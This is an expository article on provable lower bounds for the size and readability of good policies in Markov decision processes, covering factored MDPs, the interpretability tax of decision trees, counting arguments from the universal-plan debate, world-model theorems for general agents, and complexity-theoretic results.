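# Provable limits on how simple a competent policy can be

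## What makes a policy simple, and what a limit on simplicity would say

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to its next action. Thermostats and chess programs follow policies, and so do hospital staff who use a guideline to allocate scarce ventilators. Some policies fit on an index card, while others consist of billions of numbers in a neural network, and someone who reads those numbers learns almost nothing about what the system will do next. People tend to prefer simple policies when mistakes are serious, but whether a simple policy can perform as well as a complex one depends on the environment. A limit on simplicity would mean that in some environments, every policy that does well has to be large, slow or hard to understand.

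### Environments, policies and returns

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes deterministic policies, which fix one action per state, from stochastic policies, which give each action a probability.

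In one example, a machine either works or has failed, and each hour its owner either waits or reboots it. If the machine works, waiting earns 1, and the machine still works an hour later with probability 0.9. If it has failed, waiting earns nothing and it stays failed. A reboot takes the whole hour and earns nothing, but it always leaves the machine working. A deterministic policy picks one action for each of the two states, so there are four such policies.

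The policies can be compared by their expected return, which is the average, over all the chance events, of the sum of rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Let γ be 0.9, and let W and F be the expected returns from a working and a failed machine under the policy "wait while it works, reboot when it fails". Then W = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9W + 0.1F) and F = 0.9W, which gives W ≈ 9.17. Under "always wait", W = 1 + 0.81W, which gives W ≈ 5.26. The other two policies keep rebooting a working machine, so they earn nothing if the machine starts out working. So the first policy is optimal. A near-optimal policy is one that earns within a stated margin or factor of the best. "Always wait" earns 57 percent of the best, so whether it is near-optimal depends on the margin chosen beforehand.

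Explicit tables work well for two states. In *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011) study a larger example of the same kind, in which an administrator looks after a ring of machines, may reboot one per step, and earns money for every machine that works. Forty machines have more than a trillion joint states, too many to list in a table, but the description of the network stays short because a machine's next status depends only on its current status, its neighbour's status and the administrator's choice. A factored MDP uses this structure by representing each state as an assignment of values to several variables and specifying the dynamics separately for each variable.

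One way to write such dynamics is a two-layer Bayes net: a row of nodes for the variables now, a second row for the same variables one step later, and arrows from each variable to those it directly influences. Every node in the second row carries a small table. For a ring in which influence runs one way, Guestrin and colleagues use these numbers:

| Neighbour now | Machine now | Chance that the machine works next step, without a reboot |
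|---|---|---|
| works | works | 0.95 |
| failed | works | 0.475 |
| works | failed | 0.0475 |
| failed | failed | 0.0238 |

A reboot raises each entry to 1. Forty copies of this table describe the forty-machine ring. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks explain in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) that where no arrow runs from one variable to another, knowing the first is irrelevant to predicting the second variable's value one step ahead. A failure can still travel all the way round the ring over many steps.

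*On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) instead uses Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates. One circuit takes two states and an action and outputs the probability of moving from one state to the other, and a second circuit computes the reward. The paper illustrates the saving in size with a set of ten coins and one tossing action for each. A sentence can describe this system, while its explicit transition table has 10 × 2²⁰ entries, more than ten million.

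Policies for factored MDPs have the same problem. A list with one action per state is exponentially long in the number of variables, even if the action is always the same. Liberatore therefore writes policies as circuits too, with the state (and possibly the history) as input and the next action as output, so "always wait" needs only a tiny circuit. Such a policy is compact if its size is at most polynomial in the size of the environment's description. The distinction between polynomial and exponential growth is coarse, but the difference in size is large. At n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

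### Measures of simplicity

The most permissive measure of a policy's simplicity is the length of the shortest program that computes it, because this ignores how long the program runs. A few pages of code could play perfect chess by searching every continuation to the end, but no computer would finish choosing the first move. A limit on running time, the number of steps between observation and action, rules out such a program. Circuit size, the number of gates needed for inputs of a fixed length, counts both computation and stored facts. A fast program always yields small circuits, but small circuits don't guarantee a fast program, because each input length may have its own circuit with its own facts built in, and there may be no single short program that produces them all.

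Memory is a separate measure of simplicity. It is how much information a policy must carry from one moment to the next when the present observation is not enough. A card counter in blackjack, for example, does very little arithmetic but has to remember a running total.

None of these measures accounts for whether a person can read the policy. To include that, researchers usually choose a form they consider readable and count its parts. Saulières lists hierarchical policies, rules, decision trees, graphs, equations and programs. Trees are the most popular, with 27 of the survey's 88 works on interpretable policies. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, usually on one feature each, that ends in a leaf with an action. Its size is its number of leaves or its depth. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) uses trees of depth 3, which have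 at most eight leaves and so at most eight different actions, although one of its test problems, restocking an inventory, has a hundred possible actions.

The argument for small trees is that they are simulatable, meaning that a person can work out the model's output by hand in reasonable time. Vos and Verwer take the term from Zachary Lipton. Simulatability depends on the person as well as the policy, and counting nodes is not enough to measure it. In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) build two trees that sort fifty iris flowers into two species. Each tree has three splits and misclassifies two flowers. In one, the first split already separates the species fairly well and the later splits refine it, while in the other, the first split makes little sense until the reader has seen the rest.

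Size can be an even worse guide to opacity than that. A printed phone book is huge, but anyone can use it to find a subscriber's number. Finding the subscriber from the number is much harder, so even here transparency depends on the question. By contrast, a very short rule from number theory can be hard to analyze: halve a number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add 1, and repeat. From 5 the rule gives 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Suppose a policy applies this rule to whatever positive whole number it receives and presses a button once it reaches 1. A child can follow the policy by hand. The claim that it eventually presses the button for every starting number is the Collatz conjecture, which ProofAtlas, a site for mathematics done by AI agents, still described as open alongside a September 2026 manuscript on a weaker statement.

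So it makes sense to call a policy opaque with respect to a question about its behaviour if nobody can answer that question from the policy's description with reasonable effort. We can simulate the Collatz policy one step at a time, but it is opaque with respect to whether it ever acts. A proof that every good policy is large would show that no good policy fits on a card, but we would need a separate argument to establish whether anyone could understand one.

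### The interpretability tax

Once somebody has fixed a readable form L and a size limit k, the cost of insisting on them has a definite value:

tax(L, k) = (best expected return of any policy) − (best expected return of a policy in form L with size at most k)

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) defines the same quantity for classifiers, as the lowest error within the readable subset minus the lowest error overall. Bertsimas and colleagues find the best performance at every level of simplicity and call the resulting trade-off a price. The tax cannot be negative, because the readable policies are a subset of all policies. It also cannot rise as k grows.

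A tiny example has most of the features of the general case. The state is two random bits, the agent chooses 0 or 1, and it earns 1 if its choice equals the AND of the bits, which is 1 only when both are 1. Then the episode ends. With fair bits the AND is 0 three times out of four, so a one-leaf tree that always answers 0 earns 0.75. A second leaf does not help. The tree can test the first bit and safely answer 0 if that bit is 0, but if it is 1, either answer is right half the time. With three leaves the tree can test the second bit as well, and it earns 1. If each bit is instead 1 with probability 0.9, the figures change:

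| Leaves allowed | Best return, fair bits | Tax | Best return, biased bits | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The best one-leaf tree also switches its output from 0 to 1. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) contrasts tree policies with unrestricted ones. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, depends only on the current state and stays optimal for every distribution of starting states. The best policy for a given tree structure can depend on the starting distribution, and even on the history. This is because a leaf must assign the same action to every state it groups together, so the best action depends on how often each of those states occurs, and the history is evidence about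 that. A figure for the performance lost by restricting the policy to a tree therefore means little without the starting distribution.

It also depends on the vocabulary, meaning the features and operations a policy can use. If the tree can test "both bits are 1" in a single node, two leaves are enough. The units of return matter too. Random guessing earns 0.5 in this example and a perfect policy earns 1, so a loss of 0.25 is half the gap between them. Vos and Verwer rescale returns for this reason, so that a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1.

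The tax compares the policies' returns, not how closely they resemble each other. A small tree trained to copy a complicated optimal policy may use its leaves on states that its own actions never reach, so Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, warn that the best readable policy can behave differently from the unrestricted optimum. A poor copy is therefore weak evidence that the tax is high.

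Measurements can also make the gap look too small. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that a learner with little data may do better inside the readable subset, because a smaller set of candidates leaves less room for overfitting. When that happens, the measured gap is negative. The formula concerns the best policies that exist, so it does not depend on how much data the learner has.

### Complexity classes in plain words

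Most proofs that a policy must be large use computational complexity theory, which classifies yes-or-no problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the input. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 28 November 2026) illustrates the difference with Sudoku, where a grid can be painstaking to fill in but takes seconds to check. The report treats whether P equals NP as unsettled, though most computer scientists believe they differ.

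That same week, on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, this means that the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers much as the determinant is, has no polynomial-size circuits made of additions and multiplications. The result leaves P versus NP open, so bounds that assume P ≠ NP remain conditional on that unproved assumption.

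PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of limited length. This means checking whether there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on until the player wins. A computer can explore the lines of play one at a time, reusing the same memory. An MDP resembles a game against chance. Liberatore cites a proof that deciding whether a factored MDP has a policy with a given return is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. The same problem is in P when the states are listed explicitly, but only because the list makes the input exponentially longer.

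The polynomial hierarchy lies between NP and PSPACE. An NP problem is a single "is there" question. The next level allows questions like "is there a move such that every reply fails", and each further level adds one more alternation between "there is" and "every". The number of alternations is fixed at each level of the hierarchy, but in PSPACE it may grow with the input. The hierarchy collapses if extra alternations add no power beyond some level, so that all higher levels equal that one. If P = NP, the whole hierarchy collapses to P. It could still collapse to a higher level if P ≠ NP, so a proof of P ≠ NP would not establish the stronger assumption that the hierarchy does not collapse, which most theorists believe.

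P/poly, finally, is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length. The definition does not require a method for producing the circuits. This suits the study of policies, because an engineer may spend years on the controller for one environment, and only the size of the finished controller counts. A proof that no compact policy exists must therefore do more than show that computing good actions from scratch takes a long time. It must also rule out polynomial-size circuits, or show that their existence would imply something implausible, such as a collapse of the polynomial hierarchy.

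### What a limit may claim

The claim that good policies must be complicated is stronger if "good" includes near-optimal policies than if it means only optimal ones, and informal discussion doesn't distinguish the two. If the AND example is extended to ten fair bits, an optimal tree needs eleven leaves because it must test all ten bits before it can answer 1. But a single leaf that always answers 0 has an expected reward of 1023/1024, so the lower bound for optimal trees is correct but has almost no practical importance. A bound that holds for every policy within, say, ten percent of the best is much more useful.

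The meaning of a limit also depends on whether it concerns one environment or a growing family of them. For a single finite environment, "polynomial" is meaningless because some polynomial exceeds any fixed number. A lower bound must then be a specific number, such as the three leaves needed for the AND of two bits. For a family, such as rings with more and more machines, the limit describes how fast the smallest good policy grows. It may not establish at what point the growth becomes a problem, and a worst-case bound may not apply to the members of the family that people care about.

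Confusing "no simple policy exists" with "nobody can find one" is probably the most damaging mistake. Liberatore gives the extreme case of the halting problem, where the answer for any given program is one bit, yet no algorithm can find it for all programs. So we can't infer a policy's size from how hard it is to find. In a less extreme example involving readable policies, Grand-Clément and colleagues show that choosing the best tree for a one-step MDP is the same task as fitting the best classification tree to data, which is NP-hard. A good small tree may therefore exist even when finding it takes too long.

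Dziugaite and colleagues describe a case where requiring a readable rule makes learning hard. Suppose some rule of the form "A or B or C", in which each part is a list of conditions that must all hold, fits the data perfectly. No polynomial-time algorithm can reliably learn a rule in that form unless RP = NP, where RP is roughly the class of problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve. Multiplying the rule out gives a long conjunction of three-way alternatives, up to (2n)³ of them for n variables, and a rule in this form is easy to learn. Both forms compute the same function, so requiring the shorter one loses no accuracy but makes the rule harder to find.

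If no simple policy exists, more computing time won't help to find one. Liberatore's main theorem shows that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level, some factored MDPs have no compact optimal policy.

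## How much information a good policy must hold

Liberatore's theorem depends on an unproved assumption about the polynomial hierarchy. A simpler argument that some policies must be large needs no such assumption, because it only involves counting. There are few short descriptions, so if each of a huge number of policies is the right one for some environment, most of those environments need a policy with a long description. AI researchers were already disagreeing in the 1980s about whether this argument applies to real tasks.

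### The dispute over universal plans

In the 1980s, several researchers proposed robots that would not plan while they acted. The designers would work out beforehand what to do in every possible situation, and the robot would look up its current situation and act at once. Marcel Schoppers, who wanted to store the answers in a decision tree, called this a universal plan. A universal plan is a policy, since it maps situations to actions. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg objected that the size of a universal plan generally grows exponentially with the number of sensors, even if the designers use a circuit instead of a table.

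To prove this, he compared the number of plans with the number of circuits. Suppose a robot has n sensors that each read 0 or 1, and every combination of readings can occur. That makes 2ⁿ situations. If the robot has one actuator, which is either on or off, a plan makes one binary choice per situation, so a plan is a string of 2ⁿ bits and there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ plans. A circuit with g gates has far fewer degrees of freedom. Each gate has two inputs and must fix an output for each of their four combinations, so there are 16 types of gate. Each of the 2g gate inputs, and the actuator, takes its signal from one of the g gates or n sensors. So there are at most 16ᵍ × (g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹ circuits of size g. If they are to cover all the plans, then, after taking logarithms to base 2,

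4g + (2g + 1) log₂(g + n) ≥ 2ⁿ, approximately.

In a circuit with n sensors and g gates, it takes about 4 + 2 log₂(g + n) bits to specify a gate, and the gates together must specify the plan's 2ⁿ bits. With 20 sensors, the plan has 1,048,576 bits and each gate accounts for about 34, so the circuit needs about 31,000 gates. With 30 sensors, it needs about 20 million. These figures apply to almost all plans. Fewer than one 20-sensor plan in 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰ has a circuit with 30,000 gates or fewer. Rounding off the actions, such as having a robot move 1.5 inches instead of 1.6, doesn't help, because with a single actuator the plan only decides whether to move.

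Ginsberg's example of a hard task was stacking nine labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Nils Nilsson had written a universal plan for this task, but it used special sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move next. Such sensors compute much of what the policy would otherwise have to compute. In the extreme case, a sensor reports which action to take, and the policy only has to output that action.

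Ginsberg acknowledged that the counting argument also applies to planning, because a computer that runs a planning program is itself a collection of gates. If the right action were an arbitrary function of the sensor readings, a robot that planned would need just as many gates as one that didn't. Ginsberg was still optimistic about planning because people manage to figure out what to do, in a world that behaves fairly predictably.

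In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied that this predictability undermines the case against universal plans too. Vision would also take computation exponential in the number of pixels if it were an arbitrary function of them, but it has structure that a system can exploit. To show that the fruitcake task has such structure as well, Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of labelled blocks. Its central system is a circuit of 152 gates, connected to a visual system with five movable markers. The circuit can make the visual system find a block with a given label, or move a marker a set distance, to the next object or onto another marker. The visual system returns what lies under each marker.

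To copy a stack, Blockhead marks the bottom block and finds another block with the same label. It moves a second marker to the top of the pile on that block and clears the pile onto the table, one block at a time. Then it puts the block in place, moves the first marker up one block in the original stack and repeats the process until that marker reaches empty space. Chapman ran it on 45 blocks, which have 45! (about 10⁵⁶) arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them.

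The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which does the searching. Chapman admitted that the visual system was unrealistic, because it read the blocks' positions directly from the simulator instead of from an image. The marker positions are also a form of memory, so Blockhead isn't a pure function from current readings to actions. But even with all of this included, the procedure is short, and it is the same for nine blocks as for 45. So a huge number of situations does not imply a large policy. Ginsberg's bound requires the right actions in different situations to be unrelated, but in the fruitcake task they are closely related.

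Schoppers replied in the same issue of *AI Magazine* with *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*. A cache stores answers that somebody has already worked out and will probably need again, so it can be useful without containing every answer. Ginsberg had objected only to preparing for every situation, not to preparing for all the reasonably likely contingencies.

### Policies that are right most of the time

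Ginsberg's count covers only policies that choose correctly in every situation. To extend it to policies that make mistakes, suppose there are n equally frequent situations and two actions, and fair coin flips decide in advance which action is correct in each situation. A correct action earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The correct actions form a string of n bits, the answer key. A deterministic policy is also a string of n bits. If it differs from the key in en of its n bits, it is correct in a fraction 1 − e of the situations.

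For e up to one half, at most 2ⁿᴴ⁽ᵉ⁾ answer keys differ from a given policy in en places or fewer. Here H is the binary entropy,

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e),

which measures the uncertainty, in bits, about a coin that lands heads with probability e. Descriptions of B bits can specify at most 2ᴮ policies, and together these policies are good enough for at most 2ᴮ × 2ⁿᴴ⁽ᵉ⁾ keys. There are 2ⁿ keys, so covering all of them requires

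B ≥ n(1 − H(e)).

Covering only half of the keys saves just one bit, so the bound holds for typical keys and not only for the worst. With a million situations, it gives these figures:

| Share of correct choices | Bits the policy needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 |
| 99% | about 919,000 |
| 90% | about 531,000 |
| 75% | about 189,000 |
| 60% | about 29,000 |
| 50% | 0 |

Allowing mistakes makes the policy smaller, but a policy that is right 90 percent of the time must still hold more than half a million bits. This bound applies to every policy within ten percent of the best, unlike the bound for the AND of ten bits.

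A simple way to reach 90 percent is to store the correct action for 800,000 situations and always take the same action in the rest, where it will be right about half the time. This takes 800,000 bits. Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression shows that some codes come close to 531,000 bits, so the table is about 50 percent larger than necessary. But the table is much easier to read, because those codes spread each answer over many bits, and a reader can't look up one situation without running the decoder.

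The bound also assumes that all situations are equally common. If 1,000 of them account for 90 percent of visits, a policy can cache the answers for those 1,000, take a fixed action everywhere else, and be right about 95 percent of the time.

A more basic limitation is that the policy is no larger than this environment's own description, which must include the million-bit answer key. Something similar is true of every finite MDP whose probabilities and rewards are written out. A program can store that description and compute the best action when needed, and it is longer than the description only by the fixed length of the solver. So if we measure size by program length and ignore running time, a simple environment always has a simple optimal policy. We can show by counting bits that a complicated world requires a complicated policy, but for environments with short descriptions, any limit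 has to come from the computation needed to choose actions.

### What an optimal policy reveals about its environment

In the answer-key example, the correct actions are unrelated because we chose them by tossing coins. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) reaches a similar result without choosing the correct actions directly. The researchers consider environments with n states, m actions and a reward that depends on the state, with a uniform prior over transition probabilities. They prove that someone who knows only this prior gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment by learning which deterministic policy is optimal. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. The result holds for any non-constant reward function, whether rewards are discounted, summed over a finite horizon or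 averaged over the long run.

The proof first shows that two policies almost never have equal returns. The difference between their returns is a smooth (real analytic) function of the transition probabilities, and such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume, as a curve has no area in a square. Harwood and colleagues construct an environment where the difference is not zero, so it cannot be zero everywhere. Nearly every environment therefore has exactly one optimal policy.

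They then show that each of the mⁿ policies is optimal in an equal volume of environments. Suppose two policies differ only in state 7, where one goes left and the other goes right. If the first policy is optimal in some environment, swapping the consequences of "left" and "right" in state 7 makes the second optimal, because it now produces the same behaviour as the first did before. The swap doesn't change volumes, so the two policies are optimal in equally large sets of environments. The same argument works for policies that differ in several states. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to one of mⁿ equal parts, which gives log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

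This is the most information that a policy of this kind can carry, because a table listing one of m actions for each of n states takes n log₂ m bits. So under the uniform prior, no code can describe optimal policies in fewer bits on average. Some environments have trivial optimal policies, such as "always take action 1", but such environments are extremely rare when n is large.

The theorem's relevance to real tasks depends on the prior. Harwood and colleagues extend it to any prior that is unchanged by relabeling the actions. But the proof swaps actions in one state at a time, so it does not cover a world where "left" does much the same thing in every state. Most real control problems have regularities like this, and Blockhead relied on them.

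The theorem also applies only to exactly optimal policies. Suppose an environment has a million states and two actions, and half of the states give a reward of almost 1 while the rest give almost none. Under the uniform prior, each action can lead to any of the million states, with randomly drawn probabilities. The chance of landing in a high-reward state is about 0.5 for either action, with a typical deviation of only 0.0005. Choosing the better action in every state raises the average reward from 0.5 to about 0.5003. The optimal policy contains a million bits of information, but "always take action 1" achieves an average reward within 0.1% of the optimum. So the theorem by itself gives no lower bound on the information in near-optimal policies, and in large environments drawn from this prior, no such bound exists.

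A policy contains these bits before it acts. An earlier theorem concerns the information that a controller collects while acting. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure success by how much the controller reduces the entropy of a system, meaning the uncertainty about its state. They show that each bit gathered from the system allows a reduction of at most one bit beyond what a controller could achieve blindly. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) gives the inequality for a single step:

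ΔH(closed loop) ≤ ΔH(open loop) + I(X; C)

Here "closed loop" means control with sensing, "open loop" means control without it, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state and the controller. Suppose a dial is equally likely to be in any of four positions, and the controller can only rotate it. A blind rotation leaves the position just as uncertain. If the controller can see which half the dial is in, it can always turn the dial to the same half, which removes one of the two bits of uncertainty. To remove both, it has to see the exact position. Poor sensors therefore limit what a controller can do, but they don't require a large policy, since "turn the dial to zero" is a short rule.

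### Competence at many goals

An agent that pursues one goal may need to know little about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what an agent's policy must contain if the agent can achieve many goals. The environment is a finite MDP without a reward function, in which the agent observes the state and can get from any state to any other. The policy takes a goal as an additional input. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action there, and its depth is the number of subgoals. A goal can also let the agent succeed by completing either of two sequences.

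The agent can be suboptimal, but for every goal of depth up to n, it must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any policy could achieve. If δ is 0.2 and the best policy would succeed half the time, the agent must succeed at least 40 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that one can estimate every transition probability in the environment from the choices of any such agent, regardless of how it works or was trained.

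The machine from the earlier example shows how this is possible. It fails with probability 0.1 in each hour that its owner waits. Suppose an examiner doesn't know this number but can give goals to a competent agent. The examiner gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways: wait first and then see at most r failures in the next 100 hours of waiting with a working machine, or reboot first and then see more than r. The agent can complete the 100 trials either way by rebooting after each failure, but it can't influence the number of failures, so the best it can do is pick the more likely outcome.

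With r = 9, the chance of at most nine failures is 0.45, so the best first action is to reboot. With r = 10, the chance of at most ten failures is 0.58, so the best first action is to wait. The examiner asks about every r from 0 to 100 and finds that an optimal agent switches from rebooting to waiting at r = 10. This happens only if the failure probability is between about 0.096 and 0.106. With ten trials instead of a hundred, the agent would switch at r = 1, and the examiner could only conclude that the probability was between 0.067 and 0.162.

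An imperfect agent makes the switching point less precise. If δ is 0.2, the agent may already wait at r = 9, because 0.45 is more than 80 percent of 0.55. It can't do so at r = 8, where the chances are 0.32 and 0.68. The theorem turns this into a general bound for a transition with probability p:

|estimate − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.047 at depth 101 and 0.0047 at depth 10,001, so a goal must be about a hundred times deeper to make the estimate ten times more accurate. For a rare event with p = 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is 0.005, five times the probability itself, so an agent can meet the condition while holding very little information about how often such events happen.

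No such result holds for agents that only look one step ahead. An agent that wants a working machine an hour from now does best to reboot it, and an agent that wants a failed one can only wait. These choices are optimal whether the failure probability is 0.1 or 0.6. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, optimal behaviour on next-step goals doesn't narrow down the transition probabilities at all.

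They also tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on random walks of various lengths. Longer training let the agents handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The average error of the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average shortfall stayed within 4 percent.

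The method's tolerance of such failures matters because the theorem's condition is very demanding. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider deterministic agents that choose actions based on the current state and goal. They prove that if such an agent is not optimal, then for any δ below 1 it falls short of the required success rate on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. So we can't hold δ fixed for a real agent, let the depth grow without limit and conclude that its knowledge is perfect.

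Lu and colleagues instead examine transitions one at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition. If the agent does well on those goals, its estimate of the transition must be accurate, even if it does badly on others. For p = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and n = 100, their bound on the error is about 0.011, compared with 0.044 from the original theorem. But their certification procedure compares the estimate with the true probability, so the examiner must already know that probability. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly shows that agents competent over a distribution of tasks must encode a partial world model covering the actions relevant to those tasks.

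Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst-case condition with one on average performance and allows agents that choose at random. His bound on the average error has one term that shrinks like 1/√n and another proportional to the agent's average shortfall. The second term does not shrink with depth, so an agent with a constant average shortfall may remain somewhat wrong about the environment however deep its goals are.

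The original theorem assumes the agent sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows random choices, provided that δ is below one half. Otherwise an agent could toss a coin between the two alternatives and reveal nothing. The paper also gives a version for deterministic agents with full observation in which each goal offers only two simple sequences, such as one failure in a single trial or no failures in fifty. The error then shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

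Cifuentes's result holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because his goals refer to the hidden states. The agent needs knowledge only for its first action, which has to pick the likelier alternative. After that, it can wander at random and will eventually complete the required trials without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent in such a world wouldn't need to know any transition probabilities.

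What an agent must know therefore depends on what its goals are about. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) shows that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. The result assumes that the examiner can restart the environment and repeat a test. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) is about an agent that isn't told which of several environments it is in. If two of these require different actions in the same state, a near-optimal agent must remember something that tells them apart.

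These theorems don't directly bound the size of a policy. A random environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, and an agent that can achieve every deep goal must reflect all of them, whereas an optimal policy for a single reward function carries only 46 bits. But transition probabilities need not be independent. The ring of forty machines has more than 10²⁴ transition probabilities for each action, one for each pair of states, but they all follow from a four-row table and the layout of the ring. An agent that can achieve every goal in that environment must contain the equivalent of this table, though it might need a great deal of computation to use it.

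### Predictors for all simple sequences

The theorems about goals concern one environment. An agent that has to cope with many environments faces a different limit, which appears even in a task as simple as predicting the next bit of a sequence. A predictor is a policy that observes the beginning of an infinite sequence of zeros and ones and whose action is to guess the next bit. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asked how complex a predictor must be to learn every simple sequence. He measured the complexity of a sequence or predictor by the length of the shortest program that computes it. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however much time, memory and data it uses.

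Legg proved that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n, minus a constant. The proof takes any predictor and builds a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier bits, so the predictor is always wrong. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor's own program and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have a complexity above n, so the predictor's complexity must be at least about n. The limit also applies to predictors that guess at random, since each bit can be whichever one the predictor is less likely to guess.

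The bound is almost exact, because Legg describes a predictor with a complexity of about n + 2 log₂ n that learns all these sequences. It stores the number of programs of up to n bits that generate infinite sequences. To make a prediction, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until that many have produced enough output, then follows one that agrees with the sequence so far. Without the stored number, it would have no way to determine when to stop waiting for the others. The method is far too slow to use.

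A simple predictor can learn a complex sequence. The rule "always guess 0" learns any sequence that ends in zeros forever, even if it starts with a billion random bits. A predictor has to be complex only if it must learn every sequence up to some high level of complexity. Even then, the required size is modest by the standards of current software. To learn all sequences with programs of up to a million bits, a predictor needs roughly a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, while large neural networks contain billions of numbers. Legg's theorem requires networks of that size only if they must learn every sequence with a program up to a comparable size.

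Legg also shows that beyond a moderate level of complexity, attempts to analyse powerful predictors run into Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A predictor may therefore be powerful even if we cannot prove that it is.

### Whether people can read the required content

Apart from that result, the theorems in this section only establish how much information a policy must contain. The answer key with a million entries, like the phone book, is long but easy to look things up in. But someone could encrypt the answer key and give the policy a short program that decrypts one entry at a time. The policy would behave the same way and contain almost the same number of bits, but a reader without the program and its key could learn nothing from the encrypted entries. We therefore can't use a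 lower bound on the number of bits to tell these two policies apart.

The theorem about general agents also provides a way to read part of what a policy contains from the agent's answers to either-or goals, without access to its internal workings. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions to ask about. At about a hundred questions per transition, that makes about 200,000 questions, which a computer can ask automatically. Richens and colleagues suggest that such methods could help people oversee agents that understand their environment better than their supervisors do, since the recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable.

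The method recovers facts about the environment but doesn't show how the agent uses them. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't show that an agent plans with its world model, and that an agent that plans badly may know more than its choices reveal. Someone who wants to know whether the agent will ever press a certain button would still have to work that out from the model and the goal.

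There can also be too many questions to ask. The ring of forty machines has 10²⁴ transitions, which nobody could ask about one by one. But an examiner who suspects that each machine depends only on itself and its neighbour can ask about those two machines alone, and then has only four probabilities to find.

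## Factored environments with no compact good policy

The counting argument does not apply to environments with short descriptions, such as the ring of machines. If one of them has no compact good policy, the reason must be the computation needed to choose actions. In *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002) proved that, if a widely believed assumption of complexity theory holds, there are such environments in which no compact policy achieves even a tiny fraction of the best possible return.

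### Hard to find or too large to write down

Earlier researchers had shown that computing an optimal policy from the description of a factored MDP is intractable. This left open whether every factored MDP has a compact optimal policy that is merely hard to find. Allender and colleagues compare this possibility to colouring the nodes of a graph in three colours so that no two linked nodes match. Finding a colouring may take exponential time, but the colouring is only a list with one colour per node.

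As with the halting problem, a policy that only has to answer one hard yes-or-no question can be tiny, because the answer is one bit. But suppose the state contains a logical formula, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for correctly stating whether any setting of the variables makes the formula true. The same policy then has to handle every formula of a given length, and a compact policy is too small to store all the answers.

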